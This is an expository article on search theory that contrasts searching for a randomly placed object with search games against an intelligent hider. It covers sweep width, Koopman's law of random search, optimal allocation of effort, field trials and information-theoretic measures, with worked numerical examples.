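# Searching for a randomly placed object and searching for an intelligent hider

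## The searcher, the boxes and the two kinds of hider

Search theory is the mathematical study of how to look for something when looking takes time and may fail. It is a branch of operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) lists among the field's successes the hunts for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the sunken submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

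How a searcher should look for an object depends on how it got where it is. If a woman has mislaid her keys at home, their location depends on habit and accident, not on how she will search. She should start where they probably are, favouring places she can check quickly and thoroughly. If a thief hid the keys there to make her search last as long as possible, knowing her own habits helps her little. Searching in a sensible order may even hurt her, because the thief can guess that order and hide the keys in the last place she will look.

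Search theorists call the first kind of hider "nature", meaning any process that places the object without regard to the searcher. An intelligent hider is an opponent who chooses the place to make the search as hard as possible.

### Boxes, looks and probabilities

The same model covers both kinds of hider. The object is in one of several separate places, called boxes, and a look is one search of one box. Each box has a look time, t, and a detection probability, q, which is the chance that one look finds the object if it is there. The overlook probability, 1 − q, is the chance that the look misses it. Looks are usually assumed to be independent, so m looks in the right box all miss with probability (1 − q)^m. The hiding distribution, p, gives the probability that the object is in each box. Both sides know every q and t, and in the basic model the searcher moves between boxes instantly.

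Suppose that the keys are either in the hall or in the study. The hall takes t = 2 minutes to search, and a look there finds the keys, if they are there, with probability q = 0.8. The study is a mess, so a look there takes 5 minutes and finds the keys, if they are there, with probability 0.5. From experience, the woman puts the chance that the keys are in the hall at p = 0.7 and in the study at 0.3. She compares the boxes by their attractiveness, which is the chance of finding the keys on the next look per minute spent, p × q / t. (The literature calls this the Gittins index.) The hall starts at 0.28 and the study at 0.03, so she tries the hall first.

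If she finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the object is in the hall to about 0.32 and raises the probability that it is in the study to 0.68. The hall is still the more attractive box, at 0.13 against 0.07, because a search there is much quicker and more reliable, so she searches it again. If that search also fails, the study becomes the more attractive box. The statistician David Blackwell proved that a searcher who always takes the most attractive box finds the object in the shortest expected time, which here is about 6.5 minutes.

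A thief who knows how she searches puts the keys in the study. The same sequence of looks then takes her 14.6 minutes on average, more than twice as long. Her arithmetic is correct, but the probability of 0.7 she assumed is wrong when a thief chooses the hiding place.

### What the searcher wants

A searcher usually aims either to minimize the expected time to detection or to maximize the chance of detection within a limit, such as a fixed number of hours or the endurance of an aircraft. To compute the expected time, the searcher multiplies the length of each look on the list by the chance of still needing that look, then adds the products. For the mislaid keys, the sum begins 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.44 + 5 × 0.33.

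The two aims often lead to the same plan. Morse's *Search Theory* (1974) treats the chance of detection for a given effort as the normal goal and remarks that in many cases minimising expected time calls for the same strategy. Richardson explains that when the object stays still, a searcher can often construct a plan that makes the chance of detection as high as it can be at every moment. Such a plan also keeps the chance that the search is still going on as low as possible at every moment, so it minimises the expected time, which is the sum of those chances. The two aims can call for different plans when looks are long and unequal in length, since a deadline may fall in the middle of one.

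Another aim is to learn where the object is. In what Richardson calls a whereabouts search, the searcher succeeds if she finds the object or if, at the end, she correctly guesses its location. The best plan is then often to search everywhere except the most likely place, and to guess that place if the object isn't found. This is a sensible way to locate a wreck but a poor way to recover lost keys, because the searcher may never look in the place where they are.

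### The search as a game

Against a thief, the problem is a game in the technical sense, with two players whose results depend on each other's choices. It is zero-sum if one player's gain is always an equal loss to the other, as when the hider tries to maximize the time until detection and the searcher tries to minimize it. This assumption about motives does not fit every fugitive. A burglar who mostly wants to avoid prison may not care whether the police take two days or three.

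A pure strategy is a fixed plan. For the hider it is a box. For the searcher it is an endless ordered list of boxes, because any look may miss and she may have to search a box again. A mixed strategy is a plan drawn at random with chosen probabilities, and the hider's mixed strategy is called a hiding distribution. A best response is a plan that does best against a given strategy of the other player.

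The smallest example has two identical drawers, a minute to open either, and no chance of overlooking the keys.

| | Keys in the left drawer | Keys in the right drawer |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the left drawer first | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| She opens the right drawer first | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

If she always starts on the left and the thief knows it, he puts the keys in the right-hand drawer and she needs 2 minutes every time. If she tosses a coin, she needs 1.5 minutes on average wherever the keys are. The thief can toss a coin too, and then she needs 1.5 minutes on average whichever drawer she opens first. Since she can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 minutes and he can guarantee an average of at least 1.5, the value of the game is 1.5 minutes.

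John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. The hider and the searcher can therefore each publish their optimal probabilities without loss, but must keep the result of the draw secret. For example, a thief can safely announce that he tossed a fair coin to make his choice, but not that it landed heads.

Searching boxes with imperfect looks is not a finite game, because the searcher has infinitely many lists to choose from. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, explains that the theorem still holds because the hider has finitely many boxes and the time to detection is never negative. These conditions guarantee a value and a best mixed strategy for the hider, but for the searcher they guarantee only strategies that come as close to the value as she likes. Bram (1963), in *A 2-Player N-Region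 Search Game*, proved that for looks of equal length the searcher has a strategy that achieves the value exactly, and that she needs to mix no more lists than there are boxes.

Once the searcher knows an intelligent hider's probabilities, she faces the same problem as if the object had been placed at random with those probabilities, and she can solve it in the same way. The value of the game is therefore her expected search time when she searches as well as possible against the hiding distribution that is worst for her. In the house with the hall and the study, suppose a thief picks the hall one time in five and the study four times in five, which makes the two boxes equally attractive at the start. The search then takes her at least 11 minutes on average, whatever order she looks in. The value is only slightly higher than that, well above the 6.5 minutes for mislaid keys and well below the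 14.6 minutes she takes if she searches against a thief as though she had mislaid the keys herself.

The searcher randomises so that the hider cannot exploit a predictable order. This gains her nothing against a hider who is already playing well. If a thief tosses a coin to choose between two drawers, always searching the left one first works as well as any other strategy. But if she always did that, he would have a reason to stop tossing the coin and use the right drawer.

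### Two ways for a hider to adapt

An intelligent hider can be one of two kinds. One kind predicts how the searcher is likely to look, chooses a box accordingly before the search starts, and stays in it. The other reacts during the search by moving from box to box.

*Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* (Norris, 1962), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an example that contains both. A moonshiner runs an illegal still somewhere in the hills of Tennessee, and a federal agent searches one area each day until he catches him. The still earns one unit of profit a day. The moonshiner learns through spies where the agent has looked, and he can move the still at night, but moving spoils the batch in progress and costs him a fixed sum. The agent cares about deterrence and wants to keep the moonshiner's total expected profit as small as possible, so their interests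 are exactly opposed. Norris had arms control in mind, with inspectors visiting sites where a country might be building forbidden weapons.

If moving is impossible, the moonshiner's only decision is where to set up. His spies are no use to him, since he can't act on what they report. If moving is free, he can choose a new place every night, and the agent learns much less from failed looks. Norris treated these as the two limiting forms of his game and spent most of the report on the cases in between. Most of the theory of searching boxes concerns the first limit, where the hider anticipates the search and then stays put. A writer who says that a hider "adapts" may mean that he anticipates the search or that he moves during it, and the searcher's best reply is different in each case.

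### Where the two problems came from

The study of how to search for randomly placed objects began with submarines. In 1942 the US Navy set up a group under Philip Morse to improve the hunt for German U-boats. According to Morse, its first technical report, in May of that year, was on the submarine search problem. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, joined in 1943, according to *Who Was Bernard Koopman?* from INFORMS, the main American professional society for operations research. Morse had told him in a letter to "quit theorizing at a distance" (INFORMS, *Brief Biography*). Koopman's report *Search and Screening* followed in 1946 but was confidential. The open version came a decade later in three papers. *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (Koopman 1956) divided the subject into three parts: how searcher and target move relative to each other, how likely the eye,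 radar or sonar is to notice the target on a given pass, and how to direct the whole effort for the best result. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman 1957) took up the third part, including how to divide a limited amount of searching among many places.

A U-boat's captain was an intelligent hider, yet this early theory treated his boat as stationary or as moving independently of the search. Hohzaki (2016) notes in *Search Games*, a survey of the field, that Koopman's 1946 book contains no search games. He suggests this was tolerable because submarines were slow compared with the forces hunting them, so success depended mainly on the searcher's plan. The group did know about game theory. Hohzaki points out that Morse and his colleague George Kimball used it to analyse aircraft guarding a strait against submarines.

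Work on intelligent hiders had a more scattered start. Von Neumann published a hiding game in 1953, in which one player hides in a cell of a grid and the other names a row or a column. In 1962 Norris wrote that he had been unable to find any paper on the theory of search with two active sides. Joseph Bram's memorandum, dated January 1963, described the box game. The hider picks one region and stays there, the searcher looks in one region at a time, and the payoff is the expected number of looks until she finds him. The memorandum came out of the Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, under whose name *Search and Screening* had also appeared, so the same office had a part in both lines of work.

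Search games are more often traced to Rufus Isaacs's 1965 book *Differential Games*. His hider chooses a point in a region instead of a box, and his searcher travels along a path that eventually covers the whole region. In his best-known version, a monster hunts a princess around a dark room. Both move, and neither sees the other until they are almost touching. Lidbetter credits Isaacs but notes that Bram's game came first.

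Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021) connect the two lines of research in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, which extends Bram's result to boxes with different look times. In their conclusion, they compare the game with the search for an object that nature has hidden. Against nature, the searcher exploits whichever boxes are most attractive to her. An intelligent hider will "all but take away" the idea that some boxes are more attractive than others, and she concentrates on randomising so that he cannot take advantage of her. They say "all but" because in many of the games they solved, making every box exactly equally attractive at the start is not the hider's best strategy.

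## How search effort becomes a chance of detection

The woman searching the house with the hall and the study knew the detection probability of each look in advance, but a searcher at sea must work out her chance of detection from her aircraft, its hours of fuel and the stretch of water she has to search. Koopman's 1946 report showed how to do this, and rescue services still plan with his method. Richardson writes that Morse's group had established the method's central quantity, the sweep width, by the spring of 1942.

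### Sweep width

When an aircraft flies in a straight line past a drifting boat, the lateral range, x, is the distance between them at their closest point. The chance that the crew spots the boat during the pass depends on x, and the graph of that chance, p(x), is the lateral range curve. It usually peaks at the aircraft's track and falls away on both sides. The sweep width, W, is the area under the curve. It is a distance because p(x) is a probability and has no units.

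A crew that sees every boat within 1 km on either side and none beyond has a sweep width of 2 km. So does a crew that sees half the boats within 2 km on either side, or a quarter of them within 4 km. If boats are scattered evenly over the sea, all three crews find, on average, as many boats as lie in a strip 2 km wide along their path.

Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) explain that the chance of detection at any instant depends on the sensor, the object and the surroundings. Their paper, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, reviews how rescuers search for people lost on land. Sweep width combines all three factors into one number, so it applies to a particular combination, such as a tired observer looking for a raft in haze, and not just to the observer.

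Koopman also derived a lateral range curve from first principles. He imagined an observer at height h looking for a warship's wake, and assumed that the chance of noticing it at any instant is proportional to how large it looks. At distance r, a flat patch of sea has an apparent width proportional to 1/r. Its apparent length is proportional to h/r², which shrinks faster because the observer sees more distant patches at a more grazing angle. Multiplying the two gives the inverse cube law, in which the chance of detection per unit of time is kh/r³, where k stands for everything else, such as the size of the wake and its contrast with the water.

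The chance for a whole pass follows from the instants. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated an observer's successive glimpses as essentially independent trials. The chance that she misses on every glimpse is then the product of the separate chances of missing, which for a straight pass at speed v comes to exp(−2kh/(vx²)). The area under the resulting curve is W = 2√(2πkh/v), and in terms of W the curve is

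p(x) = 1 − exp(−W²/(4πx²)).

With W = 2 km, the crew detects a boat with probability 0.72 at 0.5 km, 0.27 at 1 km and 0.08 at 2 km. The formula for W also implies that a crew flying twice as fast sweeps only about 41% more sea per hour, because it sees less on each pass.

### Covering an area

Suppose the object is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. The searcher travels at speed v for a time t, so she sweeps an area of Wvt. The coverage, c = Wvt/A, is the ratio of the swept area to the whole. Her chance of detection depends on c and on the path she takes.

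The best case is exhaustive search. The searcher's sensor detects everything within W/2 of her track and nothing beyond it, and she sweeps strips with no gaps or overlaps. The chance of detection is then the share of the area she has swept, P = min(1, Wvt/A).

Koopman's law of random search covers a track that wanders. Cut the track into n equal pieces, each much shorter than the whole track but much longer than the range of the sensor, and suppose that the pieces fall in the area independently of one another. One piece sweeps Wvt/n, so it finds the object with probability c/n and misses it with probability 1 − c/n. Since the pieces are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − c/n)^n. For a coverage of 1 this is 0.349 with ten pieces and 0.366 with a hundred, and as n grows it approaches exp(−1), or 0.368. In general it approaches exp(−c), so

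P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

A random search is less likely to find the object than an exhaustive one because its sweeps overlap. At a coverage of 1, the searcher has swept an area equal to that of the whole region, but she has covered about 26% of the region at least twice and missed 37% of it. The derivation assumes a sensor that detects everything within a fixed distance and nothing beyond it. Frost (1996) points out in *The Theory of Search: A Simplified Explanation*, a guide for the US Coast Guard, that the result depends on the sensor only through its sweep width W, so the law holds for almost any sensor.

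An observer who obeys the inverse cube law and flies equally spaced parallel lines falls between these cases. An object between two lines has some chance of being detected from each, and a smaller chance from lines farther away. Koopman combined these chances and averaged them over all positions of the object to get P = erf(√π × c/2), where erf is the error function from statistics.

If W = 2 km, v = 10 km/h and A = 100 square km, the searcher sweeps 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 square km in 5 hours, which is a coverage of 1.

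| | 2.5 hours (c = 0.5) | 5 hours (c = 1) | 10 hours (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel sweeps, inverse cube law | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Random search | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The differences look larger in hours than in probabilities. To reach a 0.79 chance of detection, the searcher needs about 4 hours of exhaustive search, 5 hours of inverse-cube sweeps or 7.8 hours of random search.

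Koopman held that every real search falls between the exhaustive and the random curve. The inverse cube curve runs near the middle, which he thought explained why people used it even where they rejected its assumptions. According to Cooper and colleagues, it had been the Coast Guard's standard for 40 years. Frost objects that a real search can do worse than the random curve. Crews often fly a pattern designed for a stationary object over a drifting raft, and their path relative to the raft may then leave a large gap where the raft is.

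### What field measurements show about the assumptions

The law of random search assumes that the pieces of track are independent, that the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and that the searcher knows W.

Even a careful search can end up close to the random curve. One cause is a weak sensor with a long reach. If a crew detects objects with probability 0.5 anywhere in a wide band on each pass, parallel sweeps at a coverage of 1 succeed with probability 0.75. If the probability is 0.25 across a band twice as wide, they succeed with probability 0.68. As the detection probability falls and the band widens in proportion, the result approaches the random-search value of 0.63, because even spacing hardly matters when each sweep reaches far beyond its neighbours.

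Navigation error is another cause, since lines that stray overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, assumed a typical aircraft error of 20 miles and a sweep width of 40, and judged that the random law already applied. Frost recommends switching to it only when the error is as large as the sweep width. Both rules are cautious, because with a sharp-edged sensor, lines one sweep width apart and independent errors, the chance of detection is still about 0.76 for errors of Braga's size and about 0.69 for errors of Frost's size.

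If the pieces of track fall evenly over the area, the law holds wherever the object is, except for some edge effects. The object's position therefore need not be uniformly random. A hider gains nothing by choosing his spot inside the area, whereas he could sit in a gap if the searcher followed a fixed pattern of lines. If the object is more likely to be in one part of the area than another, the searcher can split the area into parts and apply the law to each.

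Knowing W is the hardest requirement. Koopman himself argued in *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* (1979) that anyone who applies such a law must state how to measure the quantities in it, and that numerical probabilities need objective evidence.

To measure a sweep width, researchers put out objects in known places and record which ones searchers find. *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance (Fall 1978 Experiment)* describes how, from September to October 1978, the Coast Guard anchored white 16-foot boats in Block Island Sound, off Rhode Island, and sent cutters, small boats, helicopters and aeroplanes to look for them. A microwave ranging system tracked the searchers, so analysts could plot detections and misses against lateral range and calculate the area under the curve. More trials followed over the next two decades. Frost reports that bad weather and fatigue both reduce the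 sweep width and flatten the curve. He writes that the inverse cube law predicted detection surprisingly well for fairly large objects in good conditions but overestimated it for small objects or poor conditions, and that nobody had confirmed the law as a model of eyesight in any situation.

Archaeologists have run similar trials on foot. For *Quality Assurance in Archaeological Survey* (2016), Banning, Hawkins and colleagues planted stone tools and potsherds in six fields in Jordan and Cyprus and had survey teams walk a marked line through them. The sweep width for stone was 6 to 7 m in a pasture and an olive grove. In a guava orchard it was 3.3 m for stone and 1.2 m for pottery. In the fitted curve for the pasture, the chance of noticing an object directly on the walker's line is 0.82 for stone and 0.37 for pottery, whereas under the inverse cube law it is 1.

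These figures are probably high, since the pieces were clean and some walkers went slowly. Several American states accept survey lines 30 m apart. Even with a sweep width of 7 m, that spacing gives a coverage of 0.23, so the survey misses at least three-quarters of the pieces on the surface.

Few rescue teams can run a trial before each search. Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, drew on ten experiments in North America and found a strong correlation between W and the distance at which a searcher can see the object, so planners can estimate W from that distance.

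Coverage is proportional to searcher speed, just as it is to sweep width, and planners usually assume a value for speed too. Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues (2026), in *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, analysed satellite-navigation tracks from 13 searches in Virginia. The median speed was 0.53 metres per second for searchers quickly checking a road or trail and 0.39 for searchers sweeping back and forth over an area. A planner who used the higher speed for a sweep and expected a coverage of 1 would get 0.74, and the chance of detection under the random law would be 0.52 instead of 0.63. Members of the same team also stayed about 17 m apart and matched each other's changes of speed within seconds, so their tracks resemble parallel sweeps more than independent pieces of track.

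Uncertainty about W also lowers the chance of detection. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), who studied when a searcher should give up, note that Koopman had already considered how conditions alter a sensor's performance. Suppose that W in the worked case is equally likely to be 1 km or 3 km. The average is still 2 km, but 5 hours of random search find the object with probability 0.59 instead of 0.63. If that search fails, another 5 hours find the object with probability only 0.50, even if it is certainly in the area, because the failure is evidence that W is small. The box model's assumption that repeated looks are independent therefore no longer holds.

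### Diminishing returns

In the worked case, the first five hours of random search add 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 to the chance of detection. Each hour adds 82% as much as the one before.

Braga derives the law of random search by noting that extra effort helps only if all the earlier effort has failed, which happens with probability 1 − P. A small increase in coverage therefore raises P by that increase multiplied by 1 − P. The only curve that starts at zero and grows at this rate is P = 1 − exp(−c), where c is the coverage.

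Cooper and colleagues cite the standard term "regular" for a detection function whose slope is continuous, always positive and always falling. The exponential and inverse-cube functions are regular. Exhaustive search is not, because every hour adds the same chance of detection until the searcher has swept the whole area, after which further hours add nothing. All three curves begin with the same slope, so the first few minutes in a fresh area add almost the same chance whichever curve applies.

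Banning and colleagues point out that, in a survey with a fixed budget, more work on ground that a team has already covered well may raise the chance of a find by 5 or 6%, while the same work on fresh ground could give a chance of 50 or 60%. How to divide limited effort among several places depends on these diminishing returns.

### From an area to a box

An area can be treated as a box if a stretch of searching there counts as one look. A look with coverage c has detection probability q = 1 − exp(−c) and overlook probability exp(−c). Searching the 100 square km for five hours is a look with t = 5 hours and q = 0.63. A box's detection probability can also be converted to a coverage. The hall, with q = 0.8, is equivalent to an area searched at a coverage of 1.6, and the study, with q = 0.5, to one searched at 0.7.

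Under the exponential function, the way the searcher divides her time into looks doesn't affect her chance of detection. Two 5-hour looks both miss with probability 0.37 × 0.37, or 0.14, the same as one 10-hour look. Other detection functions lack this property. Two independently planned sets of inverse-cube sweeps, each with a coverage of 1, find the object with probability 0.96, while one set at twice the density finds it with probability 0.99. A searcher who can navigate well and knows that she has 10 hours should therefore plan them as a single pattern.

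For a very short look, q is close to the coverage, Wvt/A. The attractiveness of the box, p × q / t, is then close to (p/A) × Wv, the probability per square kilometre multiplied by the square kilometres she sweeps in an hour.

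## Dividing a limited effort when the object lies at random

A searcher with ten hours of fuel and several places to look must decide how many hours to spend in each. Koopman found the answer during the war and published it in 1957. That paper extended *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953), which covers how to split a limited effort between any two related tasks.

Let p_i be the probability that the object is in place i, z_i the effort the searcher spends there, and Z her total effort. With the exponential detection function, she finds an object in place i with probability 1 − exp(−a_i z_i). The detection rate a_i is high where a little effort goes a long way. For an area A_i, an hour of searching adds a coverage of Wv/A_i, so that is the detection rate per hour. Her overall chance of success is

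P = Σ p_i (1 − exp(−a_i z_i)),

and she wants the z_i that make P as large as possible, given that none is negative and they add up to Z.

### Equal marginal returns

The marginal return of a place is the extra chance of success from a little more effort there, per unit of effort. It equals p_i a_i exp(−a_i z_i), which starts at p_i a_i, the attractiveness of the place before the search, and falls as effort there accumulates.

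If a plan spends effort in two places with different marginal returns, moving a little effort from the place with the lower return to the one with the higher return raises P. In the best plan, therefore, every searched place has the same marginal return, λ, and no unsearched place has a starting return above λ.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on effort. The searcher maximises P − λ(Σ z_i − Z), buying effort in each place until the next unit is no longer worth its price. Setting the derivative for a searched place to zero gives p_i a_i exp(−a_i z_i) = λ, and so

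z_i = (1/a_i) ln(p_i a_i / λ) if p_i a_i is greater than λ, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

A high λ leaves most of the available effort unused. Lowering λ increases the effort in the places already searched and adds new places, and the right λ is the one at which the z_i add up to Z. Because returns diminish in every place, any plan that meets these conditions is the best overall.

Suppose the object is in the first of two places with probability 0.7 and in the second with probability 0.3, and each place has a detection rate of 1. The marginal return in the first place starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.3, the initial marginal return in the second, after an effort of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Until then, the second place gets nothing. With a budget of Z = 1, the remaining 0.153 is split evenly, so the best plan is z = (0.924, 0.076). Both marginal returns are then 0.278, and the chance of success is 0.444.

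| Budget | Best division | Chance with best division | All in the first place | In proportion to p | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| 1 | (0.924, 0.076) | 0.444 | 0.442 | 0.430 | 0.393 |
| 3 | (1.924, 1.076) | 0.795 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.777 |

Concentrating on the most likely place is nearly the best plan when total effort is small, but the worst of the four when it is large. Dividing effort in proportion to probability is never the best plan here, but it is always close.

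The same holds with more places. Braga tried six ways of dividing a two-hour flight, long enough to cover two cells once, among four equal cells with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Spending all the time in the first cell gave a 0.346 chance of success, and an even split gave 0.394. The best of the six, which skipped the last cell and divided the time among the other three in proportion to probability, gave 0.450. The optimal rule also skips the last cell and gives 0.456. The chance of success changes slowly near the best plan, so a planner who has the probabilities right needs only an approximate division of the hours.

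### One plan for every budget

As λ falls, no z_i decreases, so the best plan for a small budget is the first part of the best plan for a larger one. In the example, the searcher spends her first 0.847 units of effort on the first place, then divides any further effort equally between the two places. Whenever she stops, no other plan could have given her a better chance of finding the object with the same effort.

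Search theorists call such a plan uniformly optimal. Hong (2022) explains in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* that it is desirable because it is still the best plan if someone cuts the budget halfway through, and because it makes an early finish as likely as possible. In the example, it takes an expected 1.85 units of effort to find the object, compared with 2 for an even split.

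The searcher does not need to revise the plan as she goes. Until she finds the object, she learns only that the search has failed so far, and the plan already assumes this, since later effort matters only if earlier effort has failed. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each place by the chance that the effort there would miss the object if it were there, and then rescales. In the example, after a budget of 1 has failed, the products are 0.7 × 0.397 and 0.3 × 0.926. Both are 0.278, so the object is now equally likely to be in either place. If she then receives more effort, she should split it evenly, which matches the original plan. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, notes that Koopman had shown this for two regions in his wartime report.

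In general, the best plan equalises the updated probability times the detection rate across the searched places. If the same aircraft searches areas of different sizes, the rate is Wv/A, so the searcher equalises the probability per square kilometre. If haze halves the sweep width over one area, the best plan leaves its probability per square kilometre twice as high as in the other searched areas.

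The detection rates also determine where most of the effort goes in a long search. Once she is searching every place, she divides each further unit of effort among them in proportion to 1/a, where a is a place's detection rate. Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, works through a case with three places. The object is in them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a single look in the right place finds it with probability 0.99, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. Out of 30 looks, the best plan puts about 1.5 in the first place, 11.3 in the second and 17.2 in the third. As the budget grows, the shares approach 4%, 39% and 56%, whatever the initial probabilities.

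### Spreading out from the likeliest point

The places can also be the points of a map. Engler derives this case from the case of many regions by letting the regions grow in number and shrink in size. Each point then has a probability density, and the searcher chooses a density of effort, which is the coverage at that point.

The standard example is an object whose position follows a circular normal distribution around a last known position, with standard deviation σ in each direction. The best plan is to search a disc around the centre, with the most effort in the middle and none at the edge. After t hours the coverage at distance r from the centre is H√t − r²/(2σ²), where H = √(Wv/(πσ²)), and the disc's radius is σ√(2H√t). The chance of finding the object is 1 − (1 + H√t) exp(−H√t).

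With σ = 5 km and the earlier sweep width of 2 km and speed of 10 km/h, the disc has a radius of 7.5 km after 5 hours, and the chance of success is 0.31. After 20 hours the radius is 10.6 km and the chance is 0.66. Four times the effort increases the radius by only 41%, because most of the new effort goes over ground already searched.

If the search fails, the probability density is flat inside the disc. Hong proves that the density is flat over the searched area for any continuous starting distribution, as long as the detection function is exponential with the same rate everywhere. The searched area grows outwards, and the searcher spreads each new unit of effort evenly over the part she has already searched, apart from what she spends on the new rim. Hong warns against choosing the circular normal only because its formulas are simple. If a known current carried the wreckage one way, the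 starting distribution should put more probability in that direction.

### Other detection functions

Later authors made the theorem easier to compute and less dependent on the exponential function. In *The Theory of Search: Optimum Distribution of Search Effort* (1958), Charnes and Cooper treated the discrete problem as one of convex programming, the branch of optimisation in which a plan that small changes cannot improve is the best possible. Engler judged this an important step because a computer could carry out the method. In *A Problem of Optimum Distribution of Search Effort* (1964), Arkin gave explicit formulas for the best strategy when the number of cells may be infinite.

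de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, dropped the exponential function altogether, because it suits many military searches but not, for example, prospecting for oil. His condition is the same as before with a general slope in place of the exponential one. If d(z) is the detection function and d′(z) its slope, then p × d′(z) equals λ wherever the searcher spends effort and is no greater than λ elsewhere.

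The shape of d determines how widely she should spread her effort. Under exhaustive search, the slope of d is constant until a place is completely covered, so she finishes the place with the highest probability per unit of effort before starting the next. In the two-place example, if one unit of effort covers a place completely, she puts a budget of 1 entirely into the first place and finds the object with probability 0.7.

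If the chance of detection rises slowly at first as effort increases, de Guenin's condition is still necessary for the best division of effort but no longer guarantees it. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in either of two places and d(z) = z²/(1 + z²). Splitting one unit evenly meets the condition, since the marginal returns are equal, but gives a 0.2 chance of success, while putting the whole unit in one place gives 0.25.

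Stone (1975) set out the general theory in *Theory of Optimal Search*. For regular detection functions, his theorem gives the uniformly optimal plan by lowering λ from above, as in the two-place example. Stone also shows that, with separate places, such a plan exists if each detection function is continuous, increasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort adds no more than the one before. On a continuous map the function need not be concave, because the searcher can search part of a region thoroughly and leave the rest alone, which evens out any stretches where returns rise.

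Stone also showed that a uniformly optimal plan need not exist. Suppose the object is in a shed with probability 0.4 and in an attic with probability 0.6. The shed takes one hour to search and the attic takes two. The searcher is certain to find the object if she finishes searching the right place, but has no chance of finding it before then. With one hour she should search the shed, and with two hours the attic. No single plan does both, so she needs to know her deadline to choose the best one.

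Stone's approach also extends to objects that drift at random. According to a 2017 INFORMS profile of Stone, he suggested to his colleague Scott Brown that searching for a moving object over a fixed period might be a convex programming problem. For each time step in turn, Brown's method computes the probability that the object is in each place, given that the search at all the other steps failed, and divides that step's effort as if the object were stationary with those probabilities.

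A different aim can reverse the order of search. Nakai (1982), in *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime*, considers a lost climber who may die before the rescuers arrive. In one example, the climber is in one of three places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detection rates there are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The starting returns are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24, so a searcher who only wants to find the climber begins with the first place. But the climber would survive on average for 10 hours in the first place, 3.3 in the second and 2 in the third. If the searcher gains only from finding him alive, and each hour has a cost, Nakai's best plan starts in the third place, then adds the second, and reaches the first place last.

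### Finding the object and learning where it is

A searcher learns something even from a failed search. Does she also learn the most about where the object is by following the plan most likely to find it? Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the location is certain and largest when all places are equally likely.

Barker (1977), in *Information Theory and the Optimal Detection Search*, proved that with an exponential detection function, the plan with the best chance of success also leaves the highest entropy if it fails. This follows from the levelling in the two-place example, where the best plan, if it fails, leaves each place with a probability of one half. Barker also proved a converse, that if the plan most likely to succeed always leaves the highest entropy if it fails, the detection function must be exponential.

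Pierce explains that the theorem concerns only searches that fail, so it does not show that the best search leaves the searcher as ignorant as possible on average. A successful search reduces the entropy to zero, and a fair measure of learning averages over both outcomes. For the two-place example with a budget of 1, where the entropy before the search is 0.611, the results are as follows.

| Division of effort | Chance of success | Entropy if the search fails | Average entropy afterwards |
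|---|---|---|---|
| Best for detection (0.924, 0.076) | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.385 |
| All in the first place | 0.442 | 0.690 | 0.385 |
| Even split | 0.393 | 0.611 | 0.371 |
| All in the second place | 0.190 | 0.398 | 0.323 |

The searcher learns the most by putting all her effort into the less likely place, although this gives her the smallest chance of finding the object. If she doesn't find it there, she can be 86% sure that it is in the other place. This is also the best plan for a whereabouts search, where a correct guess at the end counts as success.

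Examples of this kind had convinced researchers in the 1960s that information theory had little to offer. Koopman wrote in 1967 that attempts to apply it to search had "proved disappointing". Pierce shows that two places are an exception. With three or more places, equal detection rates and enough effort to search them all, the best plan for detection also locally maximizes average information. No other plan yields more information on average, unless there is so much effort available that the search is almost certain to succeed. With very little effort, the searcher learns fastest by searching either the most likely or the second most likely place.

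Barker's theorem also requires the detection rate to be the same everywhere. When rates differ, the best plan for detection equalises probability times rate, while the plan that leaves the highest entropy equalises the probabilities alone. In Pierce's case of 30 looks, the two plans are still close, and the highest-entropy plan would put 1.0, 11.1 and 17.9 looks in the three places.

### When the probabilities are wrong

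The theorem takes the probabilities as given. For a single lost submarine, nobody can check them against a long run of similar losses, so they express the planner's judgment. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, therefore distinguishes the chance of success the planner calculates from the true chance, which depends only on the effort she spends where the object actually is.

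In the two-place example, the planner calculates a 0.444 chance of finding the object. The true chance is 0.603 if the object is in the first place and 0.074 if it is in the second, while an even split gives 0.393 in both cases. If the object in similar losses is actually in the first place with probability 0.3, the reverse of what the planner believes, her plan succeeds with probability 0.232, well below the 0.393 from an even split. Her plan beats the even split only if the true probability of the first place is above about 0.60. An even split therefore protects against wrong beliefs about where the object is. Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, proved that with equal rates it is also the best division against an opponent who chose the place.

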